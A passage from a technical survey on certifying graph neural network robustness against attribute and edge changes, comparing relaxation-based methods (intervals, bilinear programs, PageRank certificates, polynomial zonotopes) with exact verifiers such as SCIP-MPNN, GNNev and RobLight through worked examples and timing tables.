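Liu, Peng and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one that built GNNev, tried to make certification faster in *Abstract Interpretation Based Robustness Certification for Graph Convolutional Networks*. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that replaces a set of possible values with a simpler set containing all of them, then runs the program on the simpler set. Liu, Peng and colleagues use intervals as the simpler sets. Like Zügner and Günnemann's activation bounds, these intervals start from the first layer's output.

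One version adds the $Q$ largest effects of a flip on each first-layer value. A faster version multiplies the single largest effect by $Q$. In the four-word example, with two flips and no separate local limit, the upper bound is 4.5 in the first version and 5 in the second. Both versions then pass the intervals forward through the remaining steps to the margin. A node's interval does not depend on which target the verifier is checking, so one forward pass covers every node in the graph. The backward pass, by contrast, starts from a particular target and rival.

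The comparison below is against Zügner and Günnemann's code, with the local budget set equal to the global budget. The times are for checking all the nodes in a graph, averaged over different budgets.

| Graph | Average largest certified budget, 2019 method | Same, intervals | Time, 2019 method | Time, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.82 | 7.26 | 24 s | under 1 s |
| Citeseer | 6.75 | 3.79 | 17 s | 1 s |
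| PubMed | 9.65 | 5.78 | 90 s | 6 s |

The interval method was 15 to 24 times as fast but certified only about half the budget. Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to treating each hidden value independently, which is also why intervals gave $\beta - 4$ instead of $\beta - 3$ in the earlier example. For a one-off check, the extra speed doesn't seem worth the smaller certified budget, since the older method needed only a minute and a half for all 19,717 nodes of PubMed. Speed would matter more in training, which repeats the computation after every change to the weights.

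Chen and colleagues kept the forward approach but replaced intervals with polyhedra, which are regions defined by linear inequalities. Unlike intervals, inequalities between values can represent the fact that two hidden values depend on the same attribute. In experiments on attribute changes, they obtained both tighter bounds and shorter running times. They also used the method in training. The work first appeared in 2024, and they published it in a data-mining journal in 2026.

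An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Convolutional Network Robustness Verification Algorithm Based on Dual Approximation*, keep the linear program and the relaxation of attributes to continuous values, but change how the program approximates activation functions. They also cover S-shaped functions, which bend in both directions and so do not fit the triangle used for ReLU. They report significantly better verification accuracy than earlier approaches. The "dual approximation" in the title is their technique for making activation functions convex, which is different from the dual program above.

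Newer exact tools have not made these methods redundant, because most of them solve a different problem. RobLight covers only edge changes, and SCIP-MPNN's interface does not accept attribute changes. GNNev does accept them, but the intervals that Liu and colleagues use do not limit how many attributes change, and for a paper's word list they would allow fractional values that no real paper could have. A mixed-integer program could in principle include constraints that restrict the attributes to 0 and 1 and cap the number of flips, but GNNev's published perturbation set has neither. Its intervals suit measurements such as the length of a username, but certifying against up to 12 changed words still needs a method that limits the number of flips.

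## Certifying edge changes with relaxations

The linear program for attribute changes relies on fixed edges. When the attacker can change an edge, the message along it is the product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear, even for a network without ReLUs.

### An unknown edge times an unknown value

Suppose nodes $u$ and $v$ have the values 2 and −2 and share an undirected edge that the attacker may delete. The network takes two steps, and in each step every node adds its neighbors' values to its own. Let $w$ be 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is not. After the first step, $u$ has the value $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 2w) = 2 - 2w$. In the second step, $u$ sends $v$ the message $wh$. This message is 0 on both graphs, because $h = 0$ when the edge is present and $w = 0$ when it is absent.

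Interval propagation misses this. It knows only that $w$ lies in $[0,1]$ and $h$ in $[0,2]$, so it puts the message in $[0,2]$. A linear program can do better by replacing the product with a new variable $M$ and adding four inequalities, which Bojchevski and Günnemann give in their appendix:

$$M \ge \underline{w}h + \underline{h}w - \underline{w}\,\underline{h}, \qquad M \ge \overline{w}h + \overline{h}w - \overline{w}\,\overline{h},$$
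$$M \le \underline{w}h + \overline{h}w - \underline{w}\,\overline{h}, \qquad M \le \overline{w}h + \underline{h}w - \overline{w}\,\underline{h}.$$

Each inequality comes from multiplying two quantities whose signs are known. For example, expanding $(w - \underline{w})(h - \underline{h}) \ge 0$ gives the first. This substitution is an instance of the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT).

In the example, the inequalities become $M \ge 0$, $M \ge h + 2w - 2$, $M \le 2w$ and $M \le h$. When $w$ is exactly 0 or 1, they force $M$ to equal $wh$, so exact solvers can use the same idea in their "big-M" constraints. The error comes from fractional edges. For example, at $w = 1/2$ and $h = 1$, the program allows any message from 0 to 1.

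### Exact certificates for PageRank models

In 2019, Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided most of this difficulty by certifying a different kind of network. Their model, π-PPNP, first runs an ordinary neural network on each node's attributes separately to give each node its own class scores. It then spreads the scores through the graph with personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm for ranking web pages. The edges affect only the spreading, so the verifier can treat the nodes' own scores as constants.

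The spreading is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the target $t$. At each node the walk stops with probability $1 - \alpha$, and otherwise it follows a random outgoing edge. The final score of $t$ for a class is the score for that class at the node where the walk stops, averaged over all walks. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the usual setting in the experiments, a walk takes 5.7 steps on average but has no maximum length, so every node it can reach has some influence on $t$. A node collects scores from the nodes it points to, so scores spread against the direction of the edges.

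Let $s_i$ be node $i$'s own score for the predicted class minus its own score for a rival. Define

$$x_i = s_i + \alpha\,\mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of $x_j$ over the nodes $j$ that $i$ points to. The margin at $i$ after spreading is $(1-\alpha)x_i$, so the attacker wants to make $x_t$ as small as possible.

This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which a choice at each state affects where a random process goes next. The states are the nodes, and the choice at a node is which of its fragile edges to include. The verifier uses policy iteration to avoid listing every choice, since a node with just 20 fragile edges has over a million. Policy iteration starts from any set of edits, solves a system of linear equations for the $x_i$, uses the solution to improve the edits at every node, and repeats until the edits stop changing.

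The improvement step compares $x_j$ for each possible neighbour $j$ of node $i$ with the current average $\mu_i$. Deleting an edge from $i$ to $j$ helps the attacker if $x_j$ is above $\mu_i$, with a gain of $x_j - \mu_i$. Adding one helps if $x_j$ is below $\mu_i$, with a gain of $\mu_i - x_j$. At each node, the algorithm selects the edits with the largest positive gains, up to the local budget.

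For example, let $\alpha = 1/2$, and let $p$, $q$ and $n$ be nodes that each have a self-loop as their only outgoing edge. Their own margins are 4, 1 and −3, so their values of $x$ are 8, 2 and −6. The target $t$ has its own margin equal to 0 and points to $p$ and $q$. The attacker may delete $t \to p$ and add $t \to n$. On the original graph, $\mu_t = 5$ and the margin at $t$ is 1.25.

| Edit | Gain in the first round | Margin at $t$ |
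|---|---|---|
| Delete $t \to p$ | $8 - 5 = 3$ | 0.50 |
| Add $t \to n$ | $5 - (-6) = 11$ | 0.33 |
| Both | both are positive | −0.50 |

With a local budget of one, the algorithm adds $t \to n$, and $\mu_t$ falls to 1.33. In the next round the gains are 6.67 for the deletion and 7.33 for the addition, so the algorithm keeps the addition and stops. The worst-case margin is 0.33, which certifies $t$. With a budget of two, the algorithm makes both edits, and the resulting graph is a counterexample.

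The method is exact because the attacker never has to trade off one node against another. Each $x_i$ is a constant plus a fraction of an average, so lowering the value at one node never raises the value at another. The same edits are therefore worst for every target, and one run per pair of classes covers the whole graph. With seven classes, 42 runs give the exact worst-case margins of all nodes.

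Bojchevski and Günnemann found that policy iteration took only a few rounds and a few seconds for 10,000 fragile edges. They also ran it on PubMed, treating nearly every pair of its 19,717 nodes, about 389 million pairs, as a fragile edge. Message-passing verifiers can handle far fewer possible additions.

In these tests, however, the attacker could not delete the edges of a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the nodes without forming a loop. Both directions of each tree edge were protected so that every node could still reach every other, whatever the attacker did. In the version of Citeseer tested, which has 2,110 nodes, this protected 4,218 of the 7,336 directed edges. A real attacker would not be restricted in this way, so the certified shares are higher than they would be if every edge were fragile. The restriction simplifies the mathematics, and Bojchevski and Günnemann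 write that it can be relaxed.

Lowering $\alpha$ made the predictions considerably more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. This is expected, since a small $\alpha$ gives the neighbours less influence, and at $\alpha = 0$ the network ignores the edges altogether. On Citeseer, training on the worst-case margin also raised the share of certified nodes by about 13% when the attacker could change all but one of each node's edges. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss.

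The same algorithm, with only the starting scores changed, certifies label propagation, an older method that spreads the known labels instead of a neural network's scores.

### What a global budget changes

Under a global budget, the attacker must again choose between nodes, because each edit at one node leaves one fewer for the others. The better place for an edit depends on where the walk from $t$ tends to go. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the general problem is NP-hard, because it includes the task of choosing the $k$ new links that would most increase a web page's PageRank, which was already known to be hard.

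They therefore settle for a lower bound on the margin. They add an auxiliary node for each fragile edge, which either passes the walk on or sends it back. This replaces the choice among all subsets of edges with one on/off choice per edge, and the resulting linear program grows only linearly with the number of nodes and fragile edges. The program represents local budgets exactly. Counting edits across the whole graph requires products of variables, which RLT replaces with one linear constraint.

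That constraint undercounts some edits. Let $f_i$ be the program's measure of how much of the walk passes through node $i$, and let $\overline{f}_i$ be an upper bound on it. If the program switches one of $i$'s edges completely on or off, the edit uses only

$$\frac{f_i}{\overline{f}_i}$$

of a unit of the global budget. An edit has its full price only where the traffic is at its upper bound. If a node gets a quarter of its maximum traffic, the relaxed attacker can make four edits there for the price of one, if the local budget allows it. Good upper bounds therefore matter, and the verifier can compute them by running policy iteration once per node with the aim of maximising $f_i$.

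A negative bound no longer proves that the prediction is fragile, but the verifier can test the relaxed solution's edits on the real graph, as in the attribute certificate. In tests on 150 random nodes that allowed only edge deletions, adding a global budget to the local budgets certified more nodes than using local budgets alone. The relaxation is therefore useful despite the undercounting, although Hojny and colleagues point out that the guarantee is looser in this setting.

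### Bilinear programs for graph convolutional networks

In a GCN, the edges affect both the hidden values and the final combination of scores, so the verifier cannot treat the scores as constants. Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate handles this dependence directly for edge deletions with local and global budgets.

Degree normalisation is the first obstacle. The coefficient on a message between $u$ and $v$ is $A_{uv}/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, and the degrees are themselves sums of edge variables. Letting each $A_{uv}$ vary between 0 and 1 therefore still leaves a nonconvex expression. Zügner and Günnemann instead make the whole coefficient, $\hat A_{uv}$, the variable. Deletions cannot increase a degree, and the local budget $q$ limits how far it can fall, so

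$$0 \le \hat A_{uv} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u - q)(d_v - q)}},$$

where the degrees include self-edges.

The first section's example had a node $v$ with $d_v = 4$ and a neighbour $u$ with $d_u = 2$, whose only other edge is its self-edge. With one deletion per node, the coefficient can be 0, 0.35 or 0.41, but the inequality allows any value from 0 to 0.58. The coefficient can't reach 0.58 because the only edge $u$ can lose is the one to $v$, which makes the coefficient 0. Further constraints on each row of the matrix, and on the matrix as a whole, exclude some of the impossible combinations.

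The ReLUs get a linear relaxation, as in the attribute certificate. What remains is the product of coefficients and hidden values. With the coefficients in a list $\mathbf{x}$ and the hidden values in a list $\mathbf{z}$, the problem has the form

$$\min_{\mathbf{x},\,\mathbf{z}} \; \mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{z} \quad \text{subject to linear constraints on } \mathbf{x} \text{ and } \mathbf{z} \text{ together.}$$

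This is a jointly constrained bilinear program. It is bilinear because the objective becomes linear once either list is fixed. The constraints are joint because the same deletions determine both lists. Without joint constraints, the attacker could delete an edge in one step and keep it in the next.

Applying the four RLT inequalities once gives loose bounds, so Zügner and Günnemann use branch and bound. In general, this method divides the range of a variable, solves a relaxed problem on each part, and divides any unsettled parts again. Narrower ranges make the inequalities tighter. In the example with $u$ and $v$, a single set of inequalities allows a message of up to 1. Splitting the range of $w$ into $[0, 1/2]$ and $[1/2, 1]$ lowers the limit to $1/2$ on each half.

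Further splitting does not improve on $1/2$, because $w(2-2w)$ equals $1/2$ when half the edge is present. Branch and bound removes the error from the product but not from fractional edges, and in a GCN the ReLU relaxation adds more error. A negative optimum may therefore not correspond to any real graph, and Zügner and Günnemann record such cases as "no decision". The certificate is sound but incomplete, even though the search solves the relaxed problem exactly.

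The search could in principle go on forever because the variables are continuous. But certification requires only the sign of the optimum, so the search can stop when the lower bound rises above zero, which certifies the node, or when the upper bound falls below zero. On Cora-ML, about 80% of cases finished within 50 iterations, each of which solves a linear program. Zügner and Günnemann designed the branching scheme for this problem, and it converged faster than a standard one.

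The extra computation let the method certify up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation. The tests on Cora-ML ranged from a single deletion to ten deletions with at most five per node. Zügner and Günnemann also state that changing one edge can alter the predictions of up to 11% of nodes. Since the method does not produce counterexamples, that figure is safest to read as an upper bound on the share of nodes whose predictions one edge change could alter.

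They also compared ways of training more robust networks. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked graphs, did not seem to help. Only their own 2019 method, which trains against attribute changes, consistently increased the certified share on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, even though the attacker in these tests changed edges. This may be because a network with larger margins can tolerate more of either kind of change.

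### Sets that remember which uncertainties are shared

Ladner and colleagues allow both attributes and edges to be uncertain at the same time, over several message-passing steps. They compute a set that contains every possible output of the network, instead of searching for the worst case, and check that no output in the set has the wrong class.

Their sets are polynomial zonotopes. Such a set contains all the values

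$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)\, g_i + \sum_j \beta_j\, r_j, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1].$$

The vector $c$ is the centre, and the vectors $g_i$ and $r_j$, called generators, determine how far the set extends and in which directions. The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. Each $\alpha_k$ stands for the same uncertain input, such as an edge, throughout the network. The $\beta_j$ stand for independent errors.

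For the edge between $u$ and $v$, write $w = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha$, so that $\alpha = 1$ means the edge is present and $\alpha = -1$ means it is not. Then $h = 1 - \alpha$, and the message is

$$wh = \tfrac12(1+\alpha)(1-\alpha) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\alpha^2.$$

The product of two polynomials is another polynomial, so this multiplication is exact. The resulting range is $[0, 1/2]$, the same as after branching, but computing it requires no search. The relaxation still allows fractional edges, because $\alpha$ can take any value between −1 and 1.

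The method does need approximations for functions in the network that are not polynomials, such as the activation function and the $1/\sqrt{d}$ in the degree normalisation. Ladner and colleagues replace $1/\sqrt{d}$ with a polynomial plus an error term large enough to cover the difference. In one of their examples, a straight line is off by at most 0.024, a quadratic by 0.006 and a cubic by 0.001. The error also shrinks as the node degree $d$ grows, because the curve becomes flatter.

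Tracking the dependencies increases the number of generators. With $m$ uncertain edges, the normalised adjacency matrix needs on the order of $m^3$ generators, and each of the $K$ steps multiplies by this matrix. The total therefore grows roughly as $m^{3K}$, which is polynomial in the number of edges but exponential in the number of steps. With three steps, doubling the number of uncertain edges can multiply the bound on the number of generators by $2^9 = 512$. The program can merge small generators to save time, but this makes the set larger.

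Ladner and colleagues tested the method on Cora and two collections of protein graphs, Enzymes (up to 66 nodes per graph) and Proteins (1,113 graphs with up to 238 nodes each). Up to 5% of the edges were uncertain, and the remaining edges always included a spanning tree. With nine uncertain edges, the method took 96% less time than checking all 512 possible graphs separately.

The next table shows average results for Enzymes as the number of steps increases, with 50 graphs per row. The last column gives the size of the output set, per output dimension, relative to a set computed without the error terms for $1/\sqrt{d}$.

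| Steps | Verified | Time per graph | Relative size of output set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 3 s | 1.03 |
| 2 | 94% | 16 s | 1.06 |
| 3 | 90% | 53 s | 1.13 |
| 5 | 74% | 185 s | 1.22 |
| 10 | 54% | 399 s | 2.06 |

With up to three steps, approximating $1/\sqrt{d}$ reduces the verified share only slightly. The share falls at greater depth, but this is harder to interpret because each row uses a different trained network, and the deeper networks may be less robust.

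On the protein graphs, each normalised attribute could vary by only 0.001 in either direction. Ladner and colleagues chose this radius because counterexamples were easy to find at larger radii, so the high verified shares apply to very small attribute changes. On Cora, they kept the binary attributes fixed and varied only the edges. Even with slicing, about half of Cora's nodes were relevant on average at the start of each check.

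In these experiments the attacker could delete all the uncertain edges at once, but a shared factor can also link edges. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a node that must have exactly one of two edges, and suggest that similar constructions could represent budgets. In the five-node example of the first section, let $r \to a$ have the weight $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\alpha$ and $s \to b$ the weight $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\alpha$. One edge is then present exactly when the other is absent. The hidden values are $1 + \alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$, and the margin is

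$$(1 + \alpha) + (1 - \alpha) - 1 = 1.$$

The uncertainty cancels, which proves that no single deletion changes the prediction at $t$. Interval propagation gave −1 for the same case. A budget such as "any five of these 1,000 edges" has no encoding this simple, and the experiments did not include such a budget.

### What each method gives up

| Method | Network | Edge changes | If the bound is negative |
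|---|---|---|---|
| Bojchevski and Günnemann, local budgets | PageRank models | Additions and deletions | Not robust |
| The same, with a global budget | PageRank models | Additions and deletions | Undecided |
| Zügner and Günnemann, 2020 | GCN | Deletions, with local and global budgets | Undecided |
| Ladner and colleagues | GCN with any element-wise activation function | Any subset of the uncertain edges, together with attribute intervals | Undecided |

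The PageRank certificate has the strongest guarantee and covers the most edges, but it applies only to networks that do all their nonlinear computation before using the graph. It also requires a slightly different normalisation from the original PPNP model, dividing by one node's degree instead of by the square roots of both nodes' degrees. Ladner and colleagues object that certifying the modified network, π-PPNP, leaves the robustness of the original unknown. This is a good reason not to transfer the result to an existing model, but it matters less to someone who can deploy π-PPNP itself, since its predictive performance is similar to the original's.

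For a GCN already in use, the choice of method depends on the attack. The 2020 method limits the total number of deletions, so it suits an analyst who wants to know whether a few recently inserted edges could have produced the current prediction. Polynomial zonotopes are better when a small, known set of connections is unreliable and the attributes are also imprecise. In a power grid, for instance, an attacker might be able to cut certain lines while the sensors at the nodes have measurement errors.

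None of these methods carries over easily to max aggregation. In *Graph Neural Networks*, a survey chapter on adversarial robustness, Günnemann sees this dependence on the architecture as the main limitation of such certificates, because each new kind of network is likely to need a new technique.

For GCNs, fractional edges also still leave some cases undecided. In the example with $u$ and $v$, polynomial zonotopes and branch and bound both stop at a message of $1/2$, although the message is 0 on both real graphs. A verifier that requires $w$ to be 0 or 1 gets the right answer immediately, but with $m$ fragile edges it may have to consider up to $2^m$ combinations.

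## Deciding every case by exact search

An exact verifier rarely has to try all $2^m$ combinations, because a single bound can often rule out an attack for a large group of graphs. SCIP-MPNN, GNNev and RobLight all search this way, but they differ in how they divide the graphs into groups and how much computation they spend on each group.

### How hard the problem is

Lu and colleagues prove that finding a successful attack is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed attack, but no known algorithm finds a successful attack quickly in every case. Proving robustness, the complementary problem, is coNP-complete.

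Their proof turns subset sum, a classic hard problem, into a question about a graph network. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly $T$. In the graph, the target node has one neighbour for each number, with that number as its attribute, and one more neighbour with the attribute $-T$. The network first computes the sum $y$ of the neighbours' attributes and stores $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$. It then adds these two values, which gives the predicted class a score of $|y|$. The rival class has a constant score of 1/2. The attacker may delete any edges as long as at least one remains.

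The margin is $|y| - 1/2$. Since $y$ is a whole number, the prediction changes only if $y = 0$, which requires the attacker to keep the neighbour with $-T$ and a set of numbers that add up to $T$. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 6. If $T = 8$, the original margin is $|14 - 8| - 0.5 = 5.5$, and deleting the edge from the 6 lowers it to −0.5. If $T = 10$, no subset adds up to $T$. The closest totals are 9 and 11, so the worst-case margin is 0.5 and the prediction is robust.

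The network in this proof is the same for every list of numbers, so the problem is hard even for one fixed network. Lu and colleagues show this for sum and mean aggregation. For max, their proof uses larger networks for longer lists. All three versions rely on numbers with many digits, because subset sum has a fast algorithm when the numbers are small, so the proofs don't show that a fixed network is hard to verify when every attribute is 0 or 1.

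A robustness check starts from one known graph. A different problem is to decide whether a network has some property on every possible graph, of any size. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking that every power plant the network classifies as essential has at least three substations. The paper studies quantised networks, which store each number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard had proved in 2025 that such checks are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that if each step of the network also uses a sum over all the nodes in the graph, the checks become complete for NEXPTIME or coNEXPTIME, depending on the question. NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP. But if the number of nodes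 in the counterexample is limited, finding one is NP-complete.

For networks with unrestricted numbers, it isn't obvious that robustness is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives an answer. Liu and colleagues credit Sälzer and Lange with showing in 2023 that it is decidable for node classification when the number of edges per node is limited. For edge changes to a known graph, robustness is clearly decidable because only finitely many graphs are permitted.

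### SCIP-MPNN and the mixed-integer program

Hojny and colleagues write the whole question as a mixed-integer program. Each fragile edge has a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the four inequalities from the previous section then force the message along the edge to be either 0 or the sender's value. A second kind of binary variable, $\sigma$, records whether a ReLU is on. For a ReLU with input $y$ and output $h$, the constraints are

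$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge y, \qquad h \le y - \underline{y}(1 - \sigma), \qquad h \le \overline{y}\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma = 1$, these constraints force $h = y$, and if $\sigma = 0$, they force $h = 0$. This technique is called "big-M" after the large constant that switches a constraint off. Here the activation bounds serve as the constants. If the solver lets $\sigma$ take any value between 0 and 1, the points $(y, h)$ that satisfy the constraints form exactly the triangle that Zügner and Günnemann used in their linear program.

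The solver starts with the relaxed version of the problem, in which each binary variable can take any value from 0 to 1. If the smallest margin in this version is positive, the prediction is robust. If it is negative and every binary variable in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver uses branch and bound, setting a fractional variable to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another. SCIP-MPNN stops as soon as it has determined the sign of the worst-case margin.

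Tighter activation bounds shrink the triangles, so the search needs fewer splits. One version of SCIP-MPNN computes budget-aware bounds once, before the search. Another also recomputes them during the search, using the edges the solver has already fixed. In the earlier example, a node has three neighbours with values in $[1,2]$, $[2,3]$ and $[3,4]$, the attacker can add three others with values in $[-4,-3]$, $[-3,-2]$ and $[-2,-1]$, and the budget is three edits.

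| Edges the solver has fixed | Edits left | Bounds on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | [−4, 9] |
| $[2,3]$ deleted | 2 | [−3, 6] |
| Also $[3,4]$ kept, $[-4,-3]$ left out and $[-3,-2]$ added | 1 | [−1, 4] |

In the last row, the node's neighbours have values in $[1,2]$, $[3,4]$ and $[-3,-2]$, so their sum is between 1 and 4. The attacker's best remaining edit is to add the node with a value in $[-2,-1]$, which reduces the lower bound on the sum from 1 to −1.

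Hojny and colleagues tested these versions on graph classification with three-step networks and a two-hour limit. On ENZYMES, computing the budget-aware bounds once cut the average time from 606 to 231 seconds and raised the number of settled cases from 5,579 to 5,831 out of 5,915. Recomputing them during the search averaged 246 seconds, no further improvement overall, but it cut the average on the 44 robust cases from MUTAG from 336 to 238 seconds. Hojny and colleagues therefore suggest running both versions in parallel.

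They also tried to get tighter bounds by solving a separate linear program for each end of every interval. On the robust MUTAG cases, this took 6,045 seconds on average and made the later search only five seconds shorter. The easiest problems, two-step networks on Cora and Citeseer with up to ten deletions, did not need even the quickly computed bounds. Every version settled every node in under half a second on average, and none was faster than the one with the basic bounds.

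### GNNev starts from the last step

In node classification, most variables in a mixed-integer program describe nodes far from the target. GNNev therefore starts the solver with the last message-passing step and adds earlier steps only if they are needed to decide the case.

GNNev first computes activation bounds for every step. It then uses the solver to check whether some rival class can score at least as high as the predicted class, given only the constraints for step $K$. The values that the neighbours send in this step can be anything within their bounds. If the solver finds no solution, GNNev returns "robust". If there is one, GNNev adds the constraints for step $K-1$ and checks again. It returns "not robust" only if a solution remains after it has added the constraints for every step.

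With ten incoming edges per node and $K = 3$, the first question involves 11 nodes, the next 111, and the last 1,111. The solver is incremental, so it reuses information from each question in the next.

Stopping early is sound if some subset of the constraints has no solution. If the prediction changes on a permitted graph, running the network on that graph gives every variable a value, and these values satisfy the constraints for all $K$ steps, the budgets and the activation bounds. They also satisfy every subset of these constraints, so a subset with no solution rules out such a graph. A solution to only a subset doesn't show whether an attack exists, because it may use values that no permitted graph produces. Once all the constraints are present, any solution describes a real attack, so the complete procedure is exact.

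In the five-node example, where the attacker can delete either $r \to a$ or $s \to b$, the activation bounds put both $h_a$ and $h_b$ in $[0,2]$. GNNev first asks whether

$$h_a + h_b \le 1, \qquad 0 \le h_a \le 2, \qquad 0 \le h_b \le 2$$

has a solution. It does, for instance $h_a = h_b = 0$, so GNNev adds the first step. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 if the attacker deletes $r \to a$ and $s \to b$ respectively. The new constraints are $h_a = 2 - 2x$, $h_b = 2 - 2y$ and $x + y \le 1$. An attack would now need $x + y \ge 1.5$, which the budget rules out, so GNNev returns "robust". If the attacker could delete both edges, $x = y = 1$ would be a solution and GNNev would return "not robust".

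If only $r \to a$ were fragile, $h_b$ would always be 2. The first question would then have no solution, and GNNev would certify $t$ without encoding $r$ or $s$ for the solver.

Max aggregation needs care when reimplementing GNNev. In the published constraints, a missing edge contributes 0 to the maximum, so the maximum can never be negative. This is harmless when the values are at least 0, as they are after a ReLU or with word attributes. But if a node's only remaining neighbour has an attribute of −3, the constraints give a maximum of 0 instead of −3. If an activation bound also correctly requires the maximum to be negative, the constraints would have no solution, and the verifier would wrongly return "robust".

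Starting from the last step reduced GNNev's average time by 4% to 24% in tests on three-step networks with two deletions, depending on the graph and the aggregation function. It works best on robust nodes, since GNNev has to go through every step on the others anyway. For mean aggregation on Citeseer, it was faster on 82% of the robust nodes.

### RobLight splits on edges

RobLight doesn't use a general-purpose solver. It keeps track of a partial graph, in which each fragile edge is present, absent or undecided, and the number of edits the attacker has left. It runs two quick tests on each partial graph.

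RobLight first runs the network on the graph in which every undecided edge keeps its original status. If the prediction changes, this graph is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, it uses interval propagation to bound the scores over all the graphs that can result from deciding the remaining edges. If the lower bound for the predicted class is at least as high as the upper bound for every other class, none of these graphs is an attack.

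If neither test gives an answer, RobLight picks an undecided edge and splits the group in two. In one part the edge keeps its original status, and in the other the attacker changes it, which uses one edit. When no edits are left, all the undecided edges must keep their original status, so running the network once gives the answer for the group. The search always ends because each split leaves fewer undecided edges.

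The paper prints the bound test with the two classes swapped. As printed, the test would return "robust" when every graph in the group changes the prediction. The first test would already have detected any such group, so a program that used the misprinted test would be slow but would not issue false certificates.

RobLight also treats ties differently from GNNev. Lu and colleagues count a rival class as successful only if its score is strictly higher than the predicted class's, so a prediction with a worst-case margin of exactly zero counts as robust under RobLight but not under GNNev.

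In the five-node example, the search takes three rounds.

| Partial graph | Edits left | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both edges undecided | 1 | [0, 4] | 1 | Split on $r \to a$ |
| $r \to a$ deleted | 0 | 2 | 1 | No attack |
| $r \to a$ kept, $s \to b$ undecided | 1 | [2, 4] | 1 | No attack |

Neither half contains an attack, so $t$ is robust. Listing every graph would also take three runs of the network here, but it would take more in a larger neighbourhood. If $t$ had ten neighbours like $a$ and $b$, each with its own leaf, there would be 11 graphs with at most one deletion. RobLight would still need only three rounds, because keeping a single edge guarantees a score of at least 2. Interval propagation alone leaves this case undecided.

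RobLight splits first on the edges closest to the target, because they affect the most steps and deleting one can cut off a whole branch of the graph. When that happens, RobLight ignores the undecided edges in that branch, since they can no longer influence the target. After a split, it first tries the half where the edge is changed, because that half has fewer edits left and is more likely to contain an attack. It also reuses stored values from one round to the next, as described earlier.

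With a local budget, some decisions follow from earlier ones. If a node has five undecided incoming edges and a local budget of two, once the attacker has deleted two of them, the other three must stay.

### Which tool is fastest

Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on four-step networks of width 32. They allowed only deletions and gave each case 300 seconds on a single processor thread. They tested all 2,708 nodes of Cora at budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, for a total of 10,832 cases. SCIP-MPNN appears only in the first row because it handles only sum aggregation and the weak objective, which checks one rival class.

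| Aggregation and objective | RobLight: settled, average time | GNNev: settled, average time | SCIP-MPNN: settled, average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, one rival | 10,812, 0.36 s | 7,509, 27.13 s | 8,912, 53.63 s |
| Sum, all rivals | 10,826, 0.22 s | 8,122, 23.27 s | – |
| Max, all rivals | 10,813, 0.36 s | 7,092, 93.64 s | – |
| Mean, all rivals | 10,832, 0.11 s | 7,473, 24.00 s | – |

For sum aggregation with all rivals, RobLight left 6 cases undecided and GNNev left 2,710. The averages omit these cases, so they understate the time taken, especially for GNNev. Counting each undecided case as 300 seconds, the least it could have taken, raises the averages to about 0.4 seconds for RobLight and 92 seconds for GNNev.

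Some of the cases GNNev leaves undecided are easy to settle by brute force. At a budget of one deletion, it failed to settle 419 of Cora's 2,708 nodes within the time limit. Cora has 5,429 edges, so a program could settle any of these cases by running the network at most 5,430 times, once on the original graph and once for each possible deletion. The difficulty comes from the size of the mixed-integer program. A plain loop is enough to certify against a single deletion, and the exact tools become worthwhile at larger budgets, where checking every graph takes too long.

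Whether GNNev or SCIP-MPNN performs better depends on the test. On three-step networks, Liu and colleagues found that GNNev was faster on at least 93% of Cora's nodes at every budget, averaging 5 seconds against SCIP-MPNN's 14 for a single deletion. On the four-step networks, GNNev was still faster on the cases it settled, but SCIP-MPNN settled more cases. The two comparisons used different solvers for SCIP-MPNN, so depth may not be the only reason the results differ.

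RobLight and the mixed-integer tools are fast on different cases. RobLight usually decides a non-robust node almost at once, because one of its trial runs finds a counterexample. For ten deletions on Cora with all rivals, it averaged 0.06 seconds on non-robust nodes and 1.02 seconds on robust ones. GNNev averaged 25 seconds on non-robust nodes and 10 seconds on robust ones.

Lu and colleagues attribute RobLight's speed to its use of the network's structure, which a general-purpose solver receives only as a list of constraints. Part of the difference in speed may also come from the software, since RobLight is a C program and GNNev is a Python library that builds a problem and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi.

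### What makes RobLight fast

Lu and colleagues removed parts of RobLight one at a time to find out which ones matter. The next table gives average times in seconds on Cora with a budget of ten deletions. It includes only the cases that every version could settle, so the times are lower than in the main comparison.

| Version | Sum | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
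| Recomputes every value in each round | 0.007 | 0.166 | 0.002 |
| Aggregates before multiplying by the weights | 0.021 | – | 0.011 |
| No budget-aware bounds | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Ignores graph structure when picking edges | 0.048 | 0.622 | 0.042 |
| None of these improvements | 5.143 | 6.771 | 6.183 |

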